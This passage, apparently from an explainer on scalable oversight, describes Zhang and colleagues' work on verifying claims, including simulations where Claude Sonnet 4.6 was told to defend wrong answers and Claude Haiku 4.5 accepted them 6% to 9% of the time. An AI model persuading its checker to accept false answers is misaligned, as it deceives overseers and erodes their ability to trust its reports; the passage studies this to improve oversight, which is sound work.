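Easier checks also help. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person checks a matrix product either by multiplying the matrices or by doing five rounds of Freivalds' check, which take the same total effort. Multiplying is exact in principle, but with an assumed 6.2% chance of a slip, it misses the target of accepting a false claim at most 5% of the time. The five rounds accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and still accept a true one at least 91% of the time.

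These reliability figures are assumptions, since no people took part. In the simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question, Haiku accepted it 6% to 9% of the time. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet had no such instructions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. The guarantees didn't apply, because Haiku's checks didn't follow a prescribed procedure with a known chance of exposing an error.

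They also don't apply to claims that are neither true nor false, such as matters of taste or contested judgement. A reader can check whether each statement in a summary appears in the report, and checking statements at random has a known chance of finding an invented one. But readers still have to judge whether the summary leaves out what matters most, and they may disagree.
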